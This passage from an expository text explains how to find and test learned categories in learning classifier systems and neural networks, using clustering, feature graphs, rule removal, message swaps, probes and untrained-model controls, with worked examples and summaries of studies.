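Overlapping rules add further links, as when the accurate multiplexer rule 0#00##:0 links two data bits. Liu, Browne and Xue distinguish the "natural" solutions that contain such rules from the "optimal" one. Their paper *A Comparison of Learning Classifier Systems’ Rule Compaction Algorithms for Knowledge Visualization* compares algorithms for compacting rules before drawing them. According to *Learning Classifier Systems for Understanding Patterns in Data*, a thesis from Wellington, most problems have overlapping patterns, and rule-learning methods struggle to find optimal solutions to such problems. Better drawings cannot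 fully compensate for this difficulty.

In a crowdsourced experiment for *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), people read rules faster when each feature had a fixed place in the display. Replacing symbols with graphics also helped, and neither change made people less accurate.

### Tracking the features behind each case

Zhang and colleagues got clearer results by clustering the cases instead of the rules. They used ExSTraCS, a descendant of UCS for noisy medical data. For every training case, it keeps a score for each feature. The score rises when the rules that classify the case correctly depend on that feature.

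Each time ExSTraCS returns to a case, it collects the matching rules that give the right answer and updates the scores of the features they fix:

new score = old score + 0.1 × (current value − old score)

Recent rules therefore count more than early ones. In the 11-bit experiment, ExSTraCS processed each training case about 22 times, and by the end the first update had about a tenth of the weight of the last. This helps because later rules are usually better.

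LCS-DIVE turns the scores into groups of cases as follows:

1. It trains ExSTraCS ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the cases each time.
2. It divides each case's scores by that case's highest score, because different runs find good rules at different times.
3. It averages each case's scores over the nine runs that trained on it.
4. It clusters cases that have similar scores.
5. It tests how far down the tree the splits are statistically significant.
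6. It recommends a number of clusters by finding the "elbow", the point after which extra clusters do little to reduce the spread within each cluster.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on five multiplexers. The planted groups are the sets of inputs that share an address, so their outputs depend on the same data bit.

| Multiplexer | Cases | Planted groups | Clusters recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
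| 6 bits | 500 | 4 | 4 |
| 11 bits | 1,000 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 bits | 2,000 | 16 | 16 |
| 37 bits | 5,000 | 32 | 32 |
| 70 bits | 10,000 | 64 | 65 |

The clusters matched the planted groups, except that in the largest problem the program split one group in half. The conditions were favourable because the data contained no noise and ExSTraCS classified all the test cases correctly.

The method recovers a grouping that no single rule expresses. In the six-bit problem, the inputs with address 00 are split between two rules with different answers, and clustering groups them because both rules depend on the same three bits. ExSTraCS never uses the clusters, but it does use the scores during training to guide the search for new rules. The scores therefore influence the population as well as describe it, and an early preference for certain features could reinforce itself.

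### Planted groups in noisy data

Zhang and colleagues also simulated 21 genetic datasets. Each had 20 features, one to four of which helped predict a disease. In some datasets the predictive features were the same for everyone, while in others they differed between groups of cases. About half the datasets contained no noise.

The program consistently recommended too many clusters, especially for noisy data and for data with only one real group. It recommended more than one cluster even for the simplest dataset, where a single feature determined every answer and there was no noise, because the scores of irrelevant features differed slightly.

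In another clean dataset, one feature determined the answer for half the cases and a second feature did so for the other half. LCS-DIVE found three clusters. Two each contained cases from only one planted group. The third mixed cases from both, because every case has a value for both features and the irrelevant one sometimes matches the right answer by chance. If it does so half the time, about half of all cases will fit both patterns, and no method given only the features and answers can tell which pattern produced them.

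With four such groups and heavy noise, the program failed to separate the planted groups clearly. It still distinguished the four relevant features from the 16 irrelevant ones, as it did in all 21 datasets. When one group made up 75% of the cases and the other 25%, the smaller group's features were harder to identify than the larger group's. Zhang and colleagues showed these results mainly as heat maps and did not report a rate of correct assignments, so the evidence that the program finds relevant features is stronger than the evidence that it recovers groups.

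The learning process can also hide real structure. One dataset contained two features that each helped on their own and a pair that helped only in combination. The pair's scores were much weaker than those of the individual features. Zhang and colleagues think this is because ExSTraCS favours simple rules, and a rule that fixes one feature is simpler than one that fixes two.

Simulated data of this kind are still a standard test. In *Survival-LCS*, Woodward, Bandhey and colleagues (2026) adapted ExSTraCS to predict when an event such as death will occur, and tested it on genetic datasets with similar planted patterns.

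### Four groups of patients

The planted groups show how the method can miss real groups or produce false ones when an observer applies it to data of unknown structure. Zhang and colleagues analysed data from 800 pancreatic cancer cases and 4,298 controls, using 23 known or suspected risk factors and related variables. ExSTraCS's accuracy averaged 66.75%, with the two classes weighted equally. The number of clusters recommended in LCS-DIVE was 11, but the researchers chose four after inspecting the heat maps and the accuracy within each cluster.

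Zhang and colleagues treated one cluster, with an accuracy of 2.87%, as noise. Accuracy in the others ranged from 90.89% to 97.89%. The largest cluster consisted almost entirely of men without cancer. In another, 69% of the people had cancer and 63% were women. The researchers suggested, as a hypothesis to investigate, that risk factors might work differently in men and women.

A simpler explanation is that the scores depend on which rules gave the right answer, so the clusters depend on who had cancer as well as on the risk factors. Suppose the rules mostly predict "no cancer" for men. The rules that use sex are then right about healthy men, who get high scores for it, and wrong about men with cancer, who get low scores. Two men with identical risk factors could therefore fall into different clusters, one with very high accuracy and one with very low accuracy.

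For the same reason, an observer could not use the scores to place a new patient in a cluster before knowing whether the patient had cancer. The observer could check whether the risk factors alone predict a patient's cluster. If they do not, the clusters are useful for showing where the model succeeds and fails, but they are not types of patient.

### Feature graphs

Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, draw a network of features that takes into account how useful each rule is and how much it needs each feature. They begin with two quantities. A rule's covering is the share of the cases in its class that it matches, and its error is the share of the other cases that it matches. For rule k and features i and j:

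- relevance of the rule: qₖ = covering × (1 − error)
- relevance of feature i to the rule: pₖᵢ = (error without the condition on i − error) × covering
- link between i and j: aᵢⱼ = 1 − the product over all rules of (1 − pₖᵢ pₖⱼ qₖ)

The rule 01# from the three-bit example matches two of the six mixed inputs and neither of the two inputs whose bits are all alike, so its covering is 1/3, its error is 0 and its relevance is 1/3. Removing the condition on the first bit gives #1#, which also matches 111. The error rises to 1/2, so the first bit's relevance is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The second bit's relevance is the same. The rule contributes 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/108 to the link between the two bits.

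A condition that makes no difference to a rule's errors gets a relevance of 0. This improves on simple counting, which gives such a condition as much weight as an essential one. Each feature also has a link to itself, so rules that use only one feature stay in the graph. A feature's importance is the sum of its links, including the one to itself, as a share of the total.

Each bit has a third of the importance in the six original rules and in both three-rule sets. In the four-rule set, the second bit has about half and the others a quarter each. The formula measures the relevance of conditions in the rules it is applied to, so it cannot undo a distortion introduced by compaction.

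Sirocchi and Verda tested whether their graphs could show how features work together. They generated datasets with 2,000 cases and eight features, two to six of them relevant. In some datasets, a single feature in the right range was enough to decide the answer. In others, the answer depended on whether most of the relevant features exceeded a threshold. They made ten datasets for each setting and learned the rules with decision trees.

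In the averaged graphs, features that worked alone had strong links to themselves, and features that worked together had strong links to one another. A standard importance score for decision trees separated relevant from irrelevant features but could not distinguish the two arrangements. Because Sirocchi and Verda averaged over ten datasets, the results do not show how often an observer would identify the right arrangement from a single dataset.

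They also compared four rule learners, none of them a classifier system, on a diabetes dataset. Blood glucose was the most important feature in all four graphs, but two graphs linked it strongly with age and the other two linked it with the number of pregnancies. The importance of glucose is thus better supported than any particular combination of risk factors.

### Separating patterns from chance

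Hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any data, including random numbers, so the observer needs to compare a neat heat map with what chance produces. The earlier analysis that LCS-DIVE automated begins with a permutation test. The observer shuffles the right answers among the cases, which breaks any connection between features and answers, and trains the system again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often chance alone produces an accuracy as high as the real one. The observer can use the same test for how often rules fix a feature or a pair of features.

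This comparison accounts for biases of the learning algorithm, such as a tendency toward general rules, because the same biases affect the results on shuffled data. But it takes a lot of computation. If each of 1,000 shuffles repeats a ten-part training procedure, the test requires 10,000 runs. It also needs a correction for the number of patterns tested. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold, nine or ten pairs would seem significant by chance.

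LCS-DIVE tests for clusters differently, by comparing each split in the tree with those found in data simulated from a single group. On the 11-bit multiplexer, this test accepted up to 52 clusters, although the planted structure has eight. The extra splits may reflect real but unimportant differences. For example, rules such as 0#00##:0 give some inputs slightly different scores from others with the same address. A statistically significant split is therefore weak evidence of a separate category.

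Individual rules can also look accurate by chance. A rule in Survival-LCS predicts an interval of time, and a very wide interval will often contain the right answer. Woodward and colleagues therefore reward a rule only to the extent that its correct predictions exceed what chance would produce.

Repeated runs provide another check, but their training data overlap. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two runs share eight ninths of their training cases, so both can learn the same chance pattern. Averaging their scores, as LCS-DIVE does, gives more stable results but hides disagreements between runs. To find out whether a cluster recurs, an observer has to cluster each run separately and compare the results.

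Sirocchi and Verda measured agreement directly by comparing how each training run ranked the features. Of the four scores compared, theirs gave the most stable rankings on eight of 15 datasets. But the average correlation between its rankings was below 0.5 on seven datasets, and only 0.07 on Balance Scale. That dataset describes the weights and distances on the two sides of a balance, which matter about equally, so any ranking of them is largely arbitrary. Low agreement can therefore mean that the features are equally important or that the method has found nothing.

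Whether two rule sets agree also depends on the claim. Sirocchi and Verda calculate the distance between two rule sets by subtracting one graph's links from the other's, squaring the differences, summing them and taking the square root. The two three-rule sets for "mixed" have a distance of 0, although they share no rules. They match exactly in how much each bit matters but differ in which bits explain the answer for 011.

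## Testing whether a suspected category is real

A clear pattern in a population of rules can suggest a category, but that category is only a hypothesis about how the system works. To test it, an observer has to run the system, change something, and check whether its behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts.

### Stating the claim first

A testable claim specifies which situations the category covers, which part of the system carries it, and which behaviour depends on it. In the yhwh task, where the correct prediction after h depends on the letter before h, the claim might be that the message "remember y" is on the message list when the previous letter was y, and that the system uses this message to predict w.

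Researchers make similar commitments when they study neural networks, whose internal states are long lists of numbers. They propose a simple procedure and test whether the network carries it out. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains that the answer always depends on an alignment, which pairs each variable in the procedure with part of the network and translates that part's values into values of the variable. In the yhwh task, the variable is "the previous letter", and the alignment pairs it with one message.

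An observer who looks at the data before stating a claim will often find a match by luck. Suppose 200 messages come and go at random, each present half the time, and the observer has a record of eight occasions when h was in view. Each message has a 1 in 256 chance of being present after every y and absent after every w. The chance that at least one of the 200 fits this pattern is about 54%, so a message found this way needs testing on fresh data.

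### Inputs outside the training data

Two claims about a category can agree on every training input and disagree on others. In Booker's training world, "ten 1s at the start" and "1s in positions 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9" describe the food signals equally well. An observer could separate them by changing the first ten bits of a food signal, one at a time. If the category requires all ten 1s, every change should break the match, but if it requires only the six, changing position 2, 5, 6 or 10 should make no difference. Each of the 1,023 single conditions that work perfectly in that world would give a different pattern of results, so ten test signals are enough to distinguish them.

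An observer would probably miss the pattern by watching only the organism's behaviour. When no rule matches exactly, GOFER uses the best partial match, and a food signal with one altered bit is still much closer to the food rules than to the danger rules. The organism would approach all ten signals, and an observer who recorded only its movements might conclude that none of the ten bits mattered. The observer has to record whether each match was exact. XCS presents a similar complication because it creates a rule with a random answer when no existing rule matches the input.

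New inputs can also test the memory in the yhwh task. A loop of messages that counted to four would predict the sequence perfectly without recording any letter. With learning switched off, the observer can present yhyh. If the system remembers the letter before h, it will predict w after every h. If it counts, it will predict w and y in turn, which would refute the claim that it remembers the letter.

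### Removing rules

Before removing anything, the observer should stop all learning, because the system can otherwise relearn what was removed. GOFER, for example, regained its lost danger rules after a few encounters. Freezing the rules' strengths also tests a rival explanation of the yhwh results, in which the system has no memory message but switches its answer to h after each success. If the strongest matching rule always wins, such a system will give the same answer to every h and score at most 75%, while a system that relies on the message will perform as before.

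The complete yhwh solution has five rules when y and w each have their own rule for predicting h. The table shows what happens when the observer removes one of them.

| Rule removed | Where the system fails | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IF y, predict h | At y, with no answer | 75% |
| IF w, predict h | At w, with no answer | 75% |
| IF y, post "remember y" | At h after y, where it answers y | 75% |
| IF h and "remember y", predict w | At h after y, with no answer | 75% |
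| IF h without "remember y", predict y | At h after w, with no answer | 75% |

Every removal lowers the score by the same 25 points, so a drop in the score is not evidence about memory. The location of the errors is more informative. Removing the rule that posts "remember y" does not change the answer to y but produces a specific wrong answer one step later, as the claim predicts. An error at y or w instead would count against the claim.

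In a larger population, the observer should also remove other sets of rules of the same size as controls. The control rules should be about as strong as the suspected rules and act about as often, since many rules in a typical population rarely affect the system's actions. If the suspected rules were no different from the controls, removing them would cause more of the predicted errors than each of 19 control removals only one time in 20.

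Removing a rule may have no visible effect because other rules do the same job. According to *Sparse, guided feature connections in an Abstract Deep Network* (2014), the genetic algorithm in a classifier system preserves descriptions of significant features and stores them redundantly in several rules. If two rules post "remember y", removing either one changes nothing.

Partial overlap has a similar effect. Suppose a population contains all nine accurate and fully general rules for the answer 0 in the six-bit multiplexer. Removing 000###:0 leaves only two of the eight inputs it matches, 000110 and 000111, without a rule for the right answer, so accuracy falls by about 3% at most. Removing 0#00##:0 has no effect on accuracy. An observer who removed rules one at a time could conclude that almost none of them mattered. A null result counts against a category only if the observer has removed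 every rule that could represent it.

Retraining a model after removing a rule can show that the model doesn't need the rule, but not that the original model made no use of it. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) describes a model of people's choices that combines 12 simple rules. The researchers removed each rule in turn and retrained the part of the model that weights the others. Removing one nearly redundant rule slightly improved the predictions, but the original model may still have used that rule.

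### Swapping one message for another

Removing a rule can have side effects. If the message "remember y" disappears from a crowded message list, for example, another message may take its place. Replacing the message instead keeps the list the same length and allows a more specific prediction.

Suppose the system has a message for each letter. One rule posts "remember y" after y, and another posts "remember w" after w. When h arrives, "remember y" leads to the prediction w, and "remember w" leads to the prediction y. The observer shows the system y, replaces the stored "remember y" with "remember w", and then shows it h. If the messages mean what the observer thinks, the prediction will change from w to y, even though the letter before h was y.

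The shorter solution with only one memory message responds differently to some changes:

| Letter before h | On the list when h arrives | Answer with two memory messages | Answer with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | "remember y", unchanged | w | w |
| y | "remember w" | y | y |
| y | A message that no rule uses | None | y |
| y | No memory message | None | y |
| w | "remember y" | w | w |

In the system with one memory message, replacing "remember y" with any other message has the same effect, because the system answers y whenever "remember y" is missing. Swapping in "remember w" therefore does not show that "remember w" has any meaning in this system. Placing "remember y" on the list after w is a better test, since it should produce the answer w in both systems.

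If the answer stays at w after the swap in the second row, either the system is not using the message or it has a second copy of the information. If a meaningless message changes the answer to y in a system that supposedly has two memory messages, the observer has misidentified the code. If the swap also changes the predictions at y and w, the message does more than claimed.

Neural-network researchers call this kind of test an interchange intervention. They run a network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and compare the output with the proposed procedure's output after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps for which the two outputs match.

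This percentage needs a baseline. In the yhwh task, the history and the source of the borrowed message can each be y or w, which makes four combinations. The borrowed message is the same as the original in two of them, so a system that gives the right answers but ignores its messages would still score 50%. That system would score 0% if the observer counted only the swaps that should change the answer.

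Something close to this test happened by accident in Cliff and Ross's maze. When an animal started in the right-hand of the two ambiguous cells, its memory bit still had the value that normally went with the left-hand cell, and the animal moved as if it were in that one. The reverse test would be to set the bit to 1 in the left-hand cell.

Swaps should also have no effect when both values belong to the same category. This matters in systems such as Lanzi's, which performed best when the register had more bits than it needed. If 00 and 01 both stand for "left", swapping them should not change the animal's route. If the route changes, the observer has grouped two states that the system treats differently.

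### How well random rules perform

In *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search*, Kovacs and Kerber (2004) switched off the genetic algorithm in XCS. The system could still adjust how much each rule counted in the vote, but it could no longer breed new rules. It had to solve the six-bit multiplexer with 400 random rules, the standard population size for the task. Over 100 runs it reliably reached 100% accuracy, and did so sooner than ordinary XCS.

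On the 11-bit multiplexer, 800 random rules scored about 86% and 3,200 scored about 98%, while XCS scored 100% with 800. Random rules score this high because the adjustments give inaccurate rules very little weight, and a small problem needs few accurate ones. A perfect score on the six-bit task is therefore no evidence that a system has discovered any condition.

Kovacs and Kerber could tell the two systems apart by counting how many of the 16 rules in the complete map each population contained. XCS eventually had all of them, while the random populations had about 20%, which chance explains. Each symbol in a random condition was a # with probability 0.3, and a 0 or a 1 with probability 0.35 each. The probability that a random rule matches a particular rule in the map, such as 000###:0, is 0.35³ × 0.3³ × 0.5, or about 1 in 1,700. The probability of finding at least one copy of that rule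 among 400 random rules is about 21%.

Finding 000###:0 in a trained population is weak evidence that the system learned it, but finding all 16 rules is very strong evidence, since fewer than one in ten billion random populations would contain them all.

An observer can make this count only if they know the best solution in advance. For other tasks, Kovacs and Kerber suggest checking whether the number of distinct rules falls and the average generality rises. But XCS also generalises when there is nothing to learn, so it is safer to compare it with a baseline that keeps generating random rules, which they also suggest. Like XCS, this baseline makes repeated attempts, so it shows what chance alone could find.

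### False positives in neural networks

An observer might also train a second program, called a probe, to read a category from a system's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the system uses it, and a powerful probe may simply memorise the right labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained the same kind of probe on random labels and compared the results:

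selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

High selectivity is evidence that the internal state encodes the category but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, low selectivity leaves the question open. In the yhwh system, for example, the contents of the message list differ at each of the four steps in the sequence, so a probe that stores a table can learn all 16 ways of labelling those steps "yes" or "no". Because the probe scores 100% on every labelling, selectivity is zero even for the category that the system uses.

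*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a language model. The researchers assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, and their probe still learned these labels with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real labels. Other tests had suggested that this was the most selective probe compared. The researchers therefore questioned the assumption that an internal state cannot contain the information needed to predict random labels. If the state identifies the word, a probe can learn any label assigned to that word.

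Some recent controls address more specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. The yhyh test addresses the same confusion between a category and a position in a sequence.

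#### Features of random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested a popular method for finding categories in language models. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal states from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. A language model then writes a description of a feature based on text that activates it. To score the description, a language model uses it to judge which words in new examples activate the feature.

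The researchers applied this method to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three versions that had random parameters:

- the model as it was before training;
- a version with all its parameters replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- a version that kept the trained codes for individual words and randomised the rest.

In a further control, they fed random noise into the trained model in place of the words.

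Descriptions of features from the random models often scored about as well as those from the trained ones, while the noise control scored near chance. The difference between trained and random models was smaller in large models than in small ones. Heap and colleagues note that two earlier studies, one using single-layer language models and the other using models trained on chess games, had found clear differences.

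Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. In random models, they still mostly responded to one or a few words. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe, but a network can have one without learning anything about days. As with the multiplexer score, a more specific measure showed a difference that the description score did not.

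#### Swaps that succeed too easily

Interchange interventions can also give false positives. In the yhwh task, suppose an untrained population contains one rule that answers h with w when message 0101 is present, and another that answers h with y when 1100 is present. An observer who may choose any messages could call these "remember y" and "remember w", and swapping them would change the system's answer exactly as predicted. But the system might never post these messages after y and w, in which case it remembers nothing. To prevent this, the observer can restrict the test to messages that the system itself posts after y and w.

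Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result about neural networks. Under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned perfectly with any procedure if the translation between the network's states and the procedure's variables can be as complicated as needed. One assumption is that different inputs always lead to different internal states. Each state then identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated translation can group the states in whatever way the procedure requires.

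The proof shows only that such a translation exists, so the researchers also tried to learn translations from data. One task was to determine whether two pairs of items had the same relation, with the items equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Even for a network with random parameters, the most complicated translation reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy.

In another task, Sutter and colleagues had language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters complete sentences, such as one in which Kristi gives something to Juana. The proposed procedure used one variable, the order of the names. Complicated translations achieved 100% alignment between this procedure and untrained models of every size. They could also align it with the two smallest models during training, although those models never learned the task. Simple linear translations came close to perfect alignment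 only for the fully trained version of the largest model.

A successful swap is therefore evidence about the system only if the translation is too simple to produce the success by itself. This condition is easier to meet in classifier systems because an observer can specify a single message, tag or register bit before the test. It is harder to meet if the category is spread over many messages and the observer can combine them freely. In that case, the observer should also run the same search for a translation on an untrained population.

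### Which tests researchers have run

The table summarises how far researchers have taken these tests with classifier systems. A literature search found no published study that removed the rules for a suspected category and compared the effect with that of removing a matched set of other rules. It also found none that deliberately swapped one learned internal message for another.

| Test | Closest published case |
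|---|---|
| Stating the category first | Booker's food and danger, and the letter tasks, where the designers knew what the system needed to learn |
| New inputs | Booker's second environment, where the organisms continued to learn |
| Removing rules | Rule compaction, which checks whether accuracy survives, and the accidental loss of rules in GOFER |
| Swapping internal states | The reset of the register in Cliff and Ross's maze |
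| Repeated runs | Robertson and Riolo's coupled rules, in eight runs out of ten |
| Untrained controls | Kovacs and Kerber's random rules, and Booker's untrained organisms |

Comparisons with untrained systems go back to CS-1. Bull recounts that CS-1 learned a second maze faster than an untrained system did, which shows that something useful carried over from the first maze but does not identify the rules responsible. Cliff and Ross trained ZCS separately with and without a register, so their comparison does not show how the system with a register would behave if it lost its memory after training.

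The missing tests would not take much work, because the yhwh solution needs only a handful of rules and swapping a message means changing one string at one step. However, most current classifier systems have no internal messages to swap, though an observer can still remove rules and test new inputs.

### Whether a category needs a name

A category could pass all these tests and still match no human word. Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether to call it a concept.

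One reason to require a recognisable name is that it aids communication. Forrest and Miller saw it as an advantage that an outside observer can understand high-level representations and that an external agent could use them to communicate with the system. A doctor cannot act on a group of patients that can only be defined by a list of 40 conditions. A name also lets the observer make predictions beyond the rules already examined. If a category really is "food", it should cover kinds of food that the system has not yet encountered.

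Requiring a category to match a familiar, named concept also guards against arbitrary groupings, because it excludes nearly all subsets of the possible signals. Any subset is a category in the loosest sense, so an observer who accepts every subset can always find one that fits the data.

However, the requirement excludes some categories that systems do use. GOFER's two food conditions do not match any ordinary word, but they guided the organism correctly. Recognising a category also depends on what the observer knows, and a specialist may have a word for a category that looks arbitrary to others.

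Features can also be easy to describe when a model has learned nothing, as with the random language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a language model described the features that best predicted the answers in various datasets. Some descriptions were wrong, and some features seemed unrelated to the dataset's subject. For a task about whether historical figures were male, the language model described the best feature as "references to female individuals". That feature separates the two groups well, but an observer who started from the task might have called it "male".

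The argument for requiring a category to have a name is strongest if a short, usable description also counts. Anyone can apply the description "1s in positions 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9" to a new signal and predict what GOFER's rules will match. Requiring such a description therefore excludes arbitrary groupings almost as well as requiring a name does, and the system does not have to divide the world as people do.

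Giving the category a familiar name, such as "food", makes a further claim that the observer can test separately. The string 1011001110000000 is not a food signal in Booker's training world, but it matches one of the learned conditions. If the percept rule responds to it, that is further evidence for the description in terms of six positions and evidence against the name "food".
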